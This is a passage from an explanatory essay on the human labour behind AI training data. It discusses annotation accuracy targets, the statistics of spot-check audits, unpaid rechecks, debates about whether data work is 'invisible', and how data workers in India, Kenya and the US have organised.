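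The review's generalisations are weaker. It says that high agreement scores require developers to eliminate dissenting annotators or labels, but annotators also agree when an answer is obvious, and some dissenting labels are mistakes. Its strongest evidence concerns subjective matters such as toxicity and safety. The review covers only leading English-language conferences, not journals, and it can't show how often commercial projects discard reasonable disagreement.

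Developers can set a standard without reducing every item to a single answer. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators call a message polite and 40 call it neutral. A majority vote records only "polite", while a "soft label" records the 60/40 split. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained models on both kinds of label, using three datasets where annotators often disagreed. On one, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3%. On the other two, accuracy was about the same.

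The models trained on soft labels also came closer to the annotators' spread of answers. Singh and colleagues measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which soft labels reduced by 32% on average. For each answer, this measure multiplies the annotators' share by the logarithm of the ratio of that share to the model's, and then adds up the results. In the politeness example, a model that matches the annotators' 60% and 40% split scores 0. A model that is 95% sure of "polite" scores about 0.56, although both models choose the same answer.

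*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a model that detects arguments with an unstated premise. With majority voting, the model found 60.8% of the cases annotators disagreed about most, and with soft labels it found 70.6%. The researchers changed the training objective at the same time, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

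Some developers know that forcing annotators to agree can make data less valid. Cha, Oh and colleagues interviewed 19 machine-learning practitioners for *The Grind for Good Data* (2022), and one described having to balance consistency against validity when writing instructions. A rule for every ambiguous case makes annotators more consistent, but giving all subjective cases the same label may make the data describe the world less accurately.

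Recording disagreement is more expensive, since a soft label needs several annotators for each item. A client pays for five answers when five people judge a message, but for only one when a single annotator has to correct the work, unpaid, until it matches the checker's opinion. The second method can therefore be cheaper, even though it loses information about how annotators disagree.

### What an audit of 100 items can show

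The effect of chance in spot checks is easiest to measure when every item has a clear answer. Suppose 97% of the labels in a large batch are correct, and a checker who never makes mistakes examines 100 of them at random. The probability of finding exactly *k* errors follows the binomial formula:

P(*k*) = C(100, *k*) × 0.03^*k* × 0.97^(100 − *k*)

Here C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items out of 100. The formula gives a 4.76% chance of no errors, 14.71% of one and 22.52% of two. A 98% threshold allows up to two errors, so the batch's chance of passing is the sum of these, or about 42%.

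Now suppose the annotator takes eight hours to label the batch, and needs four unpaid hours to recheck it if it comes back.

| Threshold | Errors allowed | Chance of passing | Average unpaid time for the first recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 92% | 19 minutes |
| 98% | 2 | 42% | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| 99% | 1 | 19% | 3 hours 13 minutes |

The annotator has done the same work in all three cases. If the batch pays $40, she earns $5 an hour when it passes the first time. Over many such batches, counting only the first recheck, her average falls to about $4.81 an hour with a 95% threshold, $3.88 with 98% and $3.56 with 99%.

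She may have to recheck the batch more than once. If she corrects a third of the errors, the batch becomes 98% accurate, but it still has only a 40% chance of passing a second audit with the 99% threshold. Nearly half of all such batches would come back at least twice.

This audit also serves the client badly. A client who insists on 98% accuracy will accept the 97% batch 42% of the time. If the checker examined 1,000 items instead of 100, the batch would pass only about 3% of the time, but the client or the annotation firm would have to pay for ten times as much checking.

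Zhu and Kang used the same arithmetic when they checked an AI judge that had helped them clean their data. They inspected 100 of its decisions and found no mistakes, but concluded only that its error rate was probably no higher than 3%, because a judge with that rate would produce a perfect sample almost 5% of the time. To show 99% accuracy with the same confidence, they would have needed 299 decisions without a mistake. A client who examines 100 items can't reliably tell 98% from 99%, so a contract that ties pay to the difference makes pay depend partly on chance.

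### Who sets the targets and who pays for them

Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) examined how these decisions work in practice in *Whose AI Dream?*. Between December 2020 and July 2021, they interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 industry experts who ran annotation projects in several countries, and 12 practitioners who used the data, mostly to build AI products. Sambasivan had also led the data cascades study, so the researchers cared about data quality.

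Accuracy targets depended on what the client expected. The practitioners all ranked quality and cost as their top two concerns. Annotation firms responded with three rounds of checks. Analysts, typically one for every four or five annotators, inspected every label. A senior analyst then reviewed a random sample, and the project manager checked the work before delivery. Accuracy was usually around 98% by then, but three annotators said their companies pushed for zero errors.

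The firms also set daily quotas. A team leader might base the quota on earlier projects and the client's deadline, or give a sample to several annotators and use their average speed. Annotators had no say in the quota, and firms commonly raised it once most people could meet it. One annotator's quota rose from 30 images a day to 40, then 50, then 65.

The two kinds of target made each other harder to meet. Work that failed a check came back the next morning but didn't count towards that day's quota, so an annotator with 20 rejected images had to correct them and still label 65 new ones. None of the annotators received pay for extra hours. Most were employees, and firms of this kind pay fixed salaries, so rejected work took up their time instead of reducing their pay. A fixed salary therefore protects annotators from unpaid rework only if the targets also fit into normal working hours, as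 they did at ENABLE.

Annotators often missed their targets for reasons they couldn't control. Wang and colleagues identify unclear instructions, poor images and badly designed software as the main ones. Penalising annotators for the resulting errors gives them an incentive to fix problems they don't control.

One annotator described a client who rejected a batch because the labels didn't separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original instructions. He pointed out that the car would keep at least 30 centimetres away from any object it detected, so the difference didn't matter when a fence stood in front of the grass. The people above him dismissed this as laziness. The client may have had another use for the data, but nobody gave the annotator a reason.

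The study is limited evidence about the whole industry. Most of the annotators labelled images for self-driving cars, all had degrees in engineering or technology, and the researchers could only talk to them by video because of the pandemic. Its account of unpaid correction also comes from the annotators themselves.

Whether an accuracy target is useful is a separate question from whether it is fair to annotators. A hospital may have excellent reasons to demand very precise outlines of cells, but its annotators should still be paid for the hours the outlines take. A client that pays in full for annotators to distinguish grass from gravel may be wasting money, but it isn't taking unpaid time from anyone. Payment also affects which targets clients keep. A client that paid for every recheck would have a reason to find out whether 99% accuracy produces a better model than 98%, but when annotators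 do the rechecks unpaid, it can ask for 99% without finding out.

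## To whom the work is invisible

Clients and annotation firms can know a good deal about the data work that researchers often call "hidden" or "invisible". A client may send back a batch because only 97% of the labels are right, and the firm may know who made each mistake. Critics of these terms ask who can't see the work, and what would follow if they could.

### Unseen work and uncounted work

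The concept of invisible work is older than the AI industry. In *Invisible Work* (1987), the sociologist Arlene Kaplan Daniels challenged the everyday idea that work is what people have to do to earn money. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, 2025) associates Daniels's use of the term with private, unpaid and intimate activities. For example, a family may not think of a woman's cooking as work, even though they see her do it every evening.

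In *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999), the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss argued, by Casilli's account, that an occupation becomes more visible when people describe its methods, its achievements and the problems that require special knowledge. When nobody does, others often don't regard the occupation as "real work". Star and Strauss also warned that large networked systems can hide work by making a machine appear to do what people elsewhere are doing.

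Sometimes people can see the worker but not the work. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) illustrates this part of Star and Strauss's argument with content moderators, whose colleagues may see them at their desks without noticing the effort of controlling their emotions while viewing disturbing material. Managers can also overlook work when they judge it by indicators out of context, such as speed and error rate.

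To show that an audience doesn't see the work, a researcher has to find out what that audience knows. Showing that the audience sees the work but doesn't count it requires evidence of something specific that leaves it out, such as a wage, a job title or a law.

Some definitions blur this difference. *When Technologies Are Not Enough* (2025), a study of domestic workers, defines invisible work as labour that employers, consumers or legal systems fail to notice, acknowledge, value or regulate. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* also includes labour without appropriate pay. By that standard, a cleaner whom everyone in the building greets by name does invisible work if she is underpaid. Such a broad definition fits most data work but can't identify who fails to see the work.

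### Raval's objection

In *Interrupting Invisibility in a Global World*, Noopur Raval (2021) accepts that "invisible work" has been an important concept for understanding the value of work and workers' well-being. But researchers now apply it to jobs ranging from online piecework to Uber driving and food delivery, even though customers often meet the drivers and couriers.

Raval had done fieldwork with technology workers in South Asia. Avle and Fox introduce the magazine forum that carried Raval's essay in *Tech Labor*. They write that Raval asks whose labour becomes invisible in a global workforce and whom the talk of invisibility serves. In *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, Williams and Miceli (2023) also take from Raval the questions of how the work is invisible and what happens once people see the workers.

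Casilli cites Raval's argument that the traditional concept reflects a Western point of view, and that it simplifies long-standing power relations and makes them seem natural. If a journalist in London writes that annotators in Bangalore are invisible, this may be true for the journalist's readers but not for people in Bangalore who know an annotator. The claim can also make the annotators' obscurity seem like a property of their job.

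Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli (2024) give a counterexample in *Tracing the Displacement of Data Work in AI*. Drawing on Raval, they write that data jobs in the Global South are highly visible and sought after because they offer many young people a dignified living in the service sector.

This objection corrects a careless use of "invisible", and anyone who calls the work invisible should say who doesn't see it. But the objection doesn't show that working conditions are good or that the users of AI products know who helped to make them.

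### Casilli's "inconspicuous production"

Casilli proposes replacing "invisible work" with "inconspicuous production", which the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman coined in 1970. Lieberman adapted it from "conspicuous consumption", Thorstein Veblen's term for buying things to display one's status. A lawyer's appearance before a judge is conspicuous, while putting evidence in a file is inconspicuous. Similarly, a cook in a diner prepares the ingredients out of sight, then rings a bell when the dish is ready.

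Casilli argues that every job has a ratio of conspicuous to inconspicuous work. An Uber Eats courier hands over a meal in front of the customer, but also maintains a bicycle and answers messages in the app. Workers on Mechanical Turk complete tasks that the requester can see, but also train themselves, do research and deal with complicated payments. Casilli distinguishes inconspicuous work from invisible work, by which he means whole occupations that society undervalues.

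The concept explains how people can see a worker and still overlook much of the job. Casilli uses it to criticise forecasts of automation, including a 2013 study that estimated 47% of American jobs were at risk. Researchers make such forecasts by dividing jobs into tasks and judging which of those tasks a computer could do. They can only judge the tasks they recognise, so Casilli thinks they overestimate how easily companies could automate a whole occupation.

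Casilli also claims that the less conspicuous a task is, the harder it is to automate, but this claim is now outdated. His example of a question that machines handle poorly, how many feet fit in a shoe, comes from a 2020 paper about the language model GPT-3. Current chatbots answer such questions easily.

A concept that covers every job also can't easily explain why some people suffer more than others when part of their work is overlooked. A lawyer can bill the client for hours spent on the file, while a Mechanical Turk worker usually can't charge for research. Casilli argues that platforms increase the inconspicuous share of a job and avoid paying for it. To test that, a researcher still needs to know who sees each part of the job and which of those people decide the pay.

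### What users see

In some shops, customers pick up what they want and walk out, and an AI system charges them. When the system can't tell who took what, annotators in India watch the video and correct the bill in near real time. Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe this job in *Making Data Work Count*. Almost 100 people did it, in three shifts around the clock. The client asked for extra staff during weekend sporting events so that fans could get in and out of football stadium shops quickly.

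The work is probably invisible to shoppers in the plain sense that they don't know about it, though the researchers didn't ask them. The shop's appeal is that nobody has to queue for a cashier, and a customer who receives the right bill has little reason to suspect that someone on another continent has checked it.

Williams and Miceli give a similar example from Madagascar, where workers watch security cameras day and night and report anything unusual. The company sells the cameras as "smart". They also cite an investment firm's study of 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies, which found no evidence of AI in 40% of them. Williams and Miceli take this as a sign that companies often pass off human labour as AI, but the figure can't show that, because a company without AI may be running ordinary software.

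Users also do some of the work. They identify objects in pictures to prove that they aren't robots, and they give a chatbot's answers a thumbs up or down. They can see these tasks but may not know that a company can use their responses to improve its AI, and few of them would call it work.

### What AI developers see

Developers who buy data work know that people do it, but may know little else about them. Rothschild and colleagues asked 52 requesters, most of whom had used Mechanical Turk, who the workers were. One had "no idea" who did the tasks, another called the workers "strangers on the platform", and many assumed they were reaching the general public. One requester regularly exchanged messages with a few workers on disability benefits and had come to picture the others the same way, but realised that the talkative ones were probably not typical.

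When the data disappointed them, requesters became more interested in the workers and talked about "bad actors" who cheated or clicked at random. Requesters often praised data as good, but Rothschild and colleagues report that none described an individual worker that way. The researchers conclude that workers remain largely invisible to requesters unless the requester is dissatisfied.

That claim is slightly too strong. One requester noticed a worker whose annotations were consistently good and decided he should continue. Another calculated that it was cheaper to pay extra for workers with Amazon's "Master" status, because their results were so much better. A requester who expects to hire the same people again has a reason to notice good work.

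Several requesters also monitored workers closely. One recorded their keystrokes, and another built a tool to detect copying and pasting. A third rejected answers that arrived much faster than the requester's own team had managed in trials. This check could penalise skilled workers, since someone who draws boxes around objects all day will probably be quicker than a researcher who has practised on a few.

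All the requesters were in the United States, and 38 of the 52 were buying data for research, not for a commercial product. Students conducted most of the interviews and found many of the requesters through their own contacts. The results are therefore better evidence of American academic habits than of how AI companies treat their suppliers.

Developers should find it harder to overlook data workers in their own office. Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli studied a start-up in Bangalore that they call PriceWise, which tells retailers what their competitors charge. Its software has to recognise the same product on different websites. Analysts check the matches and look for any it missed, which can mean noticing that two otherwise identical skirts have different buttons.

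In PriceWise's early days, five or six of its dozen or so employees did this work, and everyone sat in one room. Kishore, the second analyst hired, finished his data work in half a day and spent the rest of his long shifts with the developers, learning how they wrote code. After two years he became a data engineer. By 2015 the analysts were the largest team in the company, with 30 to 40 members.

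PriceWise then raised a large sum from investors in 2016–17. Around that time, it began to send more data work to firms in smaller cities, shrink its own team and hire analysts as contractors through an agency. One executive told the researchers that investors care much more about whether a company uses the latest technology. Another said the number of employees, especially analysts, had to grow more slowly than the business. By 2021 about 20 analysts remained, and only their manager and team leaders dealt with the engineers. Moving to another team within three years had become nearly impossible.

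The executives still knew about the analysts, whose checks helped PriceWise keep its promise of 95% accuracy. The larger change was that the analysts could no longer watch engineers at work and learn from them, as Kishore had. Researchers can easily miss this loss if they ask only whether other people notice the data workers.

Chandhiramowuli interned on the team for six weeks in 2021, when the pandemic had forced everyone to work from home. Remote work may explain some of the distance between the teams, but former and current analysts dated the separation to the company's growth. PriceWise had also organised the same kind of work in very different ways within ten years, which supports Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli's claim that nothing in AI technology makes data workers invisible.

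### What managers see

Managers of annotation centres see far more of the work than users or developers do. For *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli made four week-long visits to two centres in India between June and August 2022, and spent 160 hours observing. Eight teams took part, and the researchers interviewed nine senior team leaders and managers at length. Counting turned out to be part of almost everything the centres did, though the researchers hadn't set out to study numbers.

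For the cashierless shops, the client decided each week how many annotators it wanted on every shift, with the most at night, when North Americans were shopping. Team leaders took attendance at the start of the shift to make sure they had the right number, and kept a few people in reserve in case somebody fell ill.

Almost every project had an hourly tracker, usually a spreadsheet in which annotators entered how many tasks they had finished. One team leader announced that only people who had completed 25 tasks in the hour could go to lunch. Tasks from the shops arrived too irregularly for an hourly target, so the centre calculated each annotator's average time per task instead. A daily report showed this average in green if it met the agreed standard and in red if it didn't.

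When a quality checker changed an answer, the centre recorded an error against the annotator who had given it. Managers then combined speed, accuracy, attendance and "goodwill" into a performance score from 1 to 4. Goodwill covered whether annotators followed instructions and helped their teammates, and whether they often asked for time off.

The clients saw less of this detail. The daily reports they received gave the total number of tasks and hours, without a breakdown by annotator. Yet the centres needed the clients' approval for the targets they used to judge each annotator. On one mapping project, annotators tried out the work and found that 50 tasks an hour was realistic, but the client expected 60 to 70. Managers were reluctant to argue too hard because they hoped the client would give them more work.

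Monitoring software can record even more. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026) describes companies that use webcams to confirm a worker's identity and follow their movements. Companies also track mouse activity, keystrokes, breaks and idle time. The report draws on more than 35 expert interviews and three group consultations, so it is better evidence that companies use these methods than of how many do. Its preface nevertheless calls the workforce "largely hidden", which can also be true because the public doesn't see what the companies record.

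Closer monitoring can leave a manager knowing less about a worker. One of GIZ's experts described a firm where a worker under strain had been able to talk to a supervisor about a lighter workload. If software replaces that supervisor, the company may record the worker's slow afternoon more exactly without anyone knowing the reason for it.

### What families and neighbours see

Raval's objection applies best to people who live near the annotation centres. The two centres that Chandhiramowuli visited were in smaller cities and towns and hired local graduates, more than half of them women. One began in 2012 with a team of five working for a large online retailer. Ten years later, more than 1,500 annotators worked on that client's projects. People nearby would find it hard to overlook an employer of that size.

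Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli compare these jobs with the Indian call centres of the early 2000s, which also attracted young people who hoped to join a new middle class. PriceWise's analysts had fixed hours, a regular salary and the name of an AI company on their CVs. Many of them had engineering degrees and saw the job as a way into the technology industry.

However, acquaintances who knew about the analysts' job did not always think highly of it. Hansika, an analyst with an engineering degree, said that many people had asked why she didn't move to "the technical side". None of the analysts interviewed wanted a career in data work. They had learned to use a tool that existed only at PriceWise, and struggled to convince other employers that they had gained a useful skill.

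Neither study interviewed families or neighbours, so their opinions come from the workers' accounts. Communities can also see office jobs more easily than work at home. Kumuda's in-laws, for instance, had doubted that she could earn anything on Mechanical Turk.

### What the state sees

Some governments take a keen interest in data work. China regulates annotation and Bangladesh promotes platform work, but these policies treat the workers mainly as a means to accurate data, employment or foreign income.

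Employment law often leaves out data workers. Rothschild and colleagues describe American platform workers as "invisible collar" workers. Federal workplace safety rules don't cover them, and they have no human resources department to complain to. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) was about protecting consumers and holding AI systems to account, but it didn't specifically acknowledge data workers.

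Ignorance can't fully explain why governments overlook this work. American law has a category for independent contractors, and it gives them fewer protections than employees. A government can therefore know that these workers exist, and even count them in its statistics, without recognising that an employer owes them anything.

Workers' legal position also varies by country and contract. An annotator with a permanent job at an outsourcing firm in Nairobi or Bangalore is an employee in the ordinary sense. GIZ reports that rules on management by software are still new in the Global South and suggests that governments there could learn from the European Union's directive on platform work.

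### Workers in the advertising

Some companies want people to see their data workers. Leila Janah founded Sama in 2008 as a non-profit to bring digital work to poor people, a practice known as impact sourcing. Sama later became a for-profit company, but it still advertises an "ethical AI supply chain" that helps people who face the greatest barriers to work. It says it has served a quarter of the Fortune 500.

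Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), in *The poverty of ethical AI*, compared this image with what they found when they visited Sama's centres in East Africa. Workers described low wages, insecure jobs, strict discipline and sexual harassment. The researchers acknowledge that Sama had taken some steps towards decent conditions and made many changes after they presented their first results. But they conclude that the company had used its ethical reputation to attract investors, clients and corporate staff while conditions at the centres remained poor.

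Investors and clients knew that Sama's workers existed. The advertising showed them people whom a job had lifted out of poverty, but gave them a much poorer idea of what that job was like. Outsiders had few ways to check, because in 2023 hardly any rules required AI companies to disclose where their data came from. Many clients may not have tried very hard to find out, either. Muldoon and colleagues cite a survey in which companies that outsource work ranked cost and quality above social responsibility.

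One answer to Raval's question about whom the talk of visibility serves is companies like Sama, which can profit from showing their workers to the public as long as they choose what the public sees. Journalists showed a different side of Sama when they reported that its content moderators earned less than $2 an hour.

### Watched but not recognised

Researchers can still call data work invisible by arguing that being watched is different from being recognised. Rahman and Sultana make a version of this argument when they write that invisibility goes together with biased algorithms and exploitative ratings. A platform that rates workers after every job has some information about them.

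Amazon's delivery drivers in the United States are an extreme case because they are among the most closely observed workers, yet what they do is not counted as data work. According to Williams and Miceli, an app records how sharply the drivers brake and turn, and they can be penalised if cameras inside their vans detect them yawning. The data also trains the AI that monitors them, but neither their job descriptions nor the camera consent forms describe them as AI trainers.

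The Indian centres provide better evidence for the reply, because Chandhiramowuli could compare the counts with the work. To set a target, the centres measured how many tasks people could do in about an hour. Clients couldn't tell from this figure how tired those people would be after doing the same task all day for several weeks. A senior manager complained that clients didn't acknowledge this.

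The counts also discouraged careful judgement. Teju, an annotator, once had to decide whether two products were the same, but neither she nor her colleagues could tell whether one of them was a film or a video game. One colleague advised her to skip the task, because a drop in accuracy would get them called into a meeting and lectured. The tracker wouldn't show that several people had thought hard about a difficult case, and the client wouldn't find out what the annotators had learned about it.

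This reply is convincing about managers, but it changes the claim from "nobody sees these workers" to "the people who see them overlook something important". The new claim is harder to disprove, since every record leaves something out, so it needs an example of what is missing and an explanation of why that matters.

At one of the cashierless shops, an adult came in with three children, who raced around the aisles putting things in the basket while the adult took many of them out. Three or four annotators in India worked on the bill together. Each followed one child through the video, and they then agreed on what the family had taken. The centre's system could credit a completed task to only one person, so the time the others spent helping would look idle.

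## Whether recognition is enough

The centre that served the cashierless shops could change its software to credit every annotator who worked out the family's bill. That would correct the record of who did the work, but the annotators' pay, quotas and night shifts could stay the same.

Researchers who agree that data work is hidden recommend different remedies. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan want developers to make field experts co-creators and to account for their labour. Zhang and colleagues want people to question accuracy targets. Labour process theorists look first at pay and who controls the work. The table applies each remedy to the nurse who enters data in an unpaid ninth hour and to an annotator who must recheck a rejected batch.

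| Remedy | The nurse | The annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and inclusion | The project names her and asks what the model should detect, but the hour may stay unpaid | The dataset records her doubts about unclear clips, but the recheck may stay unpaid |
| Different quality targets | A shorter form saves her some time | Fewer batches come back, unless her manager raises the daily quota |
| Pay and control | The hospital pays for the hour or lets her refuse it | The firm pays for rechecks and gives annotators a say in quotas |

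A project could adopt all three. But adding names to a dataset's documentation costs almost nothing, while paying for thousands of extra hours is expensive, so a company has a reason to offer only credit.

### Who profits from hidden work

In *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, Yigang Qin and EunJeong Cheon criticise research that stops at making hidden work visible. They reviewed studies of labour in human–computer interaction, the field where the papers on surplus labour and precision labour appeared. They searched titles and abstracts for "labor" or "labour", found 483 papers, and kept the 223 that dealt seriously with working conditions, labour relations or wages. A second search, for words such as "worker", "employer" and "Marx", added 90, for a total of 313 papers up to November 2025.

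Qin and Cheon found that researchers commonly brought hidden labour to light, described workers' experiences or designed tools to help them. Many described a hardship and recommended a design without explaining what caused the hardship. Wage theft is one of their examples. An app that logs hours can help a worker prove that her employer owes her money. But a researcher could also ask how the employer split the job into fragments with unpaid gaps between them, and look for a way to join the fragments.

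Qin and Cheon also distinguish invisible work from invisible labour. Work is any useful activity, whereas labour, in their sense, produces value for a business that invests money to make more. Someone who manages a household budget does work that outsiders don't see, but no company profits from it. When volunteers moderate a social media platform, the owner does profit. Qin and Cheon believe companies hide work because doing so is profitable, so they want researchers to ask how hidden work yields profit. They question whether public recognition gives workers what they need, and suggest that wages and working conditions may deserve more attention.

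The review illustrates this gap in the research better than it measures it. One author, already guided by labour process theory, read selected parts of the papers, and the published account doesn't report how many of the 313 omit profit. The buyer's profit also doesn't explain every case of hiding. The Bangladeshi freelancer who worked through a friend's American account hid himself to earn more.

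### The nurse's hour and the rejected batch

Applying Qin and Cheon's question to surplus labour means examining the agreement under which the nurse's records leave the hospital, rather than what developers think of her. A researcher would ask who sells the finished model and what the developer would have paid to hire people to collect the same data. Suppose 100 nurses each enter data for an extra hour on 200 days a year. At $6.25 an hour, the rate for a nurse who earns $50 in eight hours, their time is worth $125,000, whether or not the documentation names them.

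The distinction works less well in a public clinic that builds the model for its own patients. The nurse's ninth hour there counts only as invisible work, although she loses as much time as her colleague in the private hospital. A researcher looking only for profit would overlook her, but Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan's call to account for experts' labour would cover her work.

*Labor, Capital, and Machine* mentions precision labour only in a list of hidden labour behind AI, but its argument easily applies to it. When an annotator rechecks a batch unpaid, the client gets more accurate labels at the same price, and the annotation firm satisfies the client without paying for more hours. Both have a financial reason to leave the recheck out of the contract.

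Labour process theory also suggests why a lower accuracy target might not help annotators much. An employer who buys eight hours of a worker's time wants as much output from it as possible. If annotators spend less time on rechecks, their manager can raise the quota, as Indian annotation firms commonly did once most workers could meet the existing one. The client would then receive more labels, and the annotators would be as tired as before.

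Praise can serve the same purpose. The sociologist Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where workers treated their piece-rate quotas as a game, which they called "making out". Their enjoyment of beating the quota helped the employer get more work out of them. Qin and Cheon see a similar effect in the badges, titles and rankings on gig platforms, which give workers a sense of achievement while drawing them into overwork. An annotation centre that names its most accurate annotator of the month recognises a real skill, but may also persuade her to do another unpaid recheck.

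### The argument without Marx's theory of value

Qin and Cheon rely on Marx's theory that only human labour creates new value. Most economists reject this theory, and without it, an employer's profit doesn't by itself show that the employer has taken something from the workers.

The theory is also an awkward basis for their practical advice. Nothing marks when a worker has earned her wage, so a researcher can't time surplus labour. Exploitation, for Marx, also doesn't depend on low pay. A well-paid annotator still does surplus labour if her firm profits from her work. The demand for better wages therefore needs a further argument, for example that an employer should pay for all the hours it requires.

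Most of labour process theory survives this objection. Qin and Cheon summarise the theory in four principles, and only the claim that surplus value arises in the labour process depends directly on Marx's account of value. Someone who rejects that account can still accept that competition pushes employers to keep reorganising production, and that managers need some form of control because buying a person's time doesn't guarantee effort. The remaining principle is that employers and workers have conflicting interests, although employers also need workers' cooperation. Mainstream economists study similar problems under the names of incentives and bargaining power.

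A researcher who knows nothing about Marx can still ask who saves money when an annotator rechecks a batch without pay, and why the annotator can't refuse. The researcher could answer much of this from contracts, invoices and timesheets.

### What workers can do with a record

The best argument for recognition is that workers need it to win anything else. A nurse who wants payment for an extra hour has to show that she worked it. Studies in Qin and Cheon's review describe workers who fought wage theft by spotting discrepancies in their pay, documenting their work and claiming the money.

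An older case shows how much it can matter whether an activity is called work. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of volunteers ran chatrooms for the internet company AOL without pay. They eventually protested and brought a class action, which settled for $15 million in 2011, according to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026).

Some data workers have no copy of their own contract, which makes it hard to prove that an employer broke it. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) describes moderators in Kenya and Nigeria who obtained contracts and non-disclosure agreements that nobody had given them. They used the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people to request the personal data an organisation holds about them.

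Legal recognition can matter as much as evidence. The Pulitzer Center's *From Invisible Labor to Worker-Led AI Accountability in Kenya* (2026) describes a workshop where participants complained that Kenyan law has no clear category for this kind of digital work. They argued that without one, workers have no baseline for wages, leave or compensation. Creating the category would give a court or a union something to enforce, though it would not raise anyone's pay immediately.

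Pidoux and colleagues take the phrase "struggle for recognition" from the philosopher Axel Honneth, who argued that the esteem people receive for their work affects how they value themselves. The African moderators in the project did not object to the work itself, but wanted recognition for their skills and decent conditions in which to use them. Qin and Cheon's contrast between recognition and better conditions can obscure the fact that, for these workers, the two are parts of one demand.

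Recognition also has a narrower meaning in labour relations, where an employer recognises a union by agreeing to bargain with it. According to Omelo and Nyarianya, in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, a Kenyan court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. The ruling is not specific to data work. It could help an annotator employed by an outsourcing firm, but only if her workplace has a collective agreement.

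### What changed after workers organised

Turkopticon, the browser add-on that Irani and Silberman built for Mechanical Turk workers, is an early test of what visibility can do. Its most practical effect was to make requesters visible to workers, although the subtitle of their 2013 paper described the aim as interrupting "worker invisibility". A worker who reads that a requester rejects good work can choose a different task. Research covered by Qin and Cheon found that Mechanical Turk workers reduced the risk of rejection by avoiding bad clients and sharing their experiences.

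Sharing reviews on Turkopticon gives workers more control over which tasks they accept and may save them some unpaid work. But Turkopticon couldn't take away requesters' right to refuse payment. Collective action proved harder than sharing reviews. When other researchers designed a platform where Mechanical Turk workers could plan campaigns, the discussions alternated between stalling and friction.

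The Data Workers' Inquiry lets workers investigate and write about their own industry. *Just Send us Pictures of Your feet* (Oyange, 2026) draws on nine interviews to examine consent when companies collect data about people's bodies for AI. James Oyange used to moderate TikTok videos, and his inquiry led to the founding of the Data Safety Alliance. Workers gained control over how the public hears about their work, and a group that can campaign for them. But an inquiry can't oblige an employer to change a contract, and founding an organisation does not by itself secure a pay agreement.

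Oyange was also one of five members of the African Content Moderators Union who wrote the supply-chain study with Pidoux and colleagues. Between August 2024 and March 2025, the union and the non-profit PersonalData.IO held weekly meetings, pooled what the members knew about companies and designed a questionnaire around the union's goals. They mapped 17 large firms operating in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. The questionnaire drew 81 responses, which described short contracts, routine overwork and wages below national averages.

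The survey had too few answers to establish how common these conditions are across a continent. It is more useful for showing a union which firms and clients to approach. The members took the map to journalists and gave interviews about it, but publicity doesn't oblige any of the 17 firms to negotiate. All five union authors had already left their companies, and they say their contracts ended in retaliation for their advocacy.

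Kenya's Data Labelers Association has a broader membership. Its president, Joan Kinyua, told the AI Now Institute that workers founded it because they had nobody to turn to when, for example, a month's pay did not arrive. A visit from a German works council encouraged them. According to 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, the association is campaigning for better pay and mental health care, and against strict non-disclosure agreements.

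There is some sign that contracts are changing. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports that CloudFactory now offers three- and six-month contracts on new Kenyan projects, and links this to two years of attention to the association. WageIndicator treats this as progress, although a worker on a three-month contract still can't plan a year's rent. The paper doesn't give the length of earlier contracts or show that the campaign caused the change.

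Pay remained low. WageIndicator and the association surveyed 57 workers, who had earned about $200 on average from their main platform or firm in the previous month. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men, and no women, earned enough to cover their living and work costs by WageIndicator's measure. The sample is small, and the survey took place during mass layoffs, so the results can't show whether the association had affected anyone's pay.

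American campaigns also have difficulty finding the right employer to bargain with. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States, who worked for 28 vendors, between April and July 2025. Some of those at GlobalLogic, which supplies labour for Google products, were actually employed by one of at least seven subcontractors. A subcontractor may have little room to raise wages if its fee from GlobalLogic is fixed, while Google can say that it employs none of these people.

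The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance. Workers feared that discussing their conditions might breach their non-disclosure agreements. AWU-CWA and TechEquity call on AI companies and their contractors to let workers organise and bargain without that risk. The survey supports these demands but does not show that the campaign has improved pay or contracts. The organisers also recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints.

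### The Kenyan lawsuits and the end of Sama

Kinyua believes public criticism works where the law doesn't. She told the AI Now Institute that workers should name companies such as Meta because these companies dislike bad publicity. Events at Sama show the risk for people whose jobs depend on one client.

In February 2026, Sama workers in Nairobi told Swedish journalists that they had seen intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses, including people undressing and having sex. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract* reports that Meta then ended its contract with Sama, and that 1,108 workers received six days' notice. The disclosure led British and Kenyan regulators to investigate how Meta handled its customers' privacy. In Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama said it had tried and failed to persuade its client to keep the work there.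 The workers lost their jobs within months of speaking out, though the timing doesn't prove that Meta was punishing anyone.

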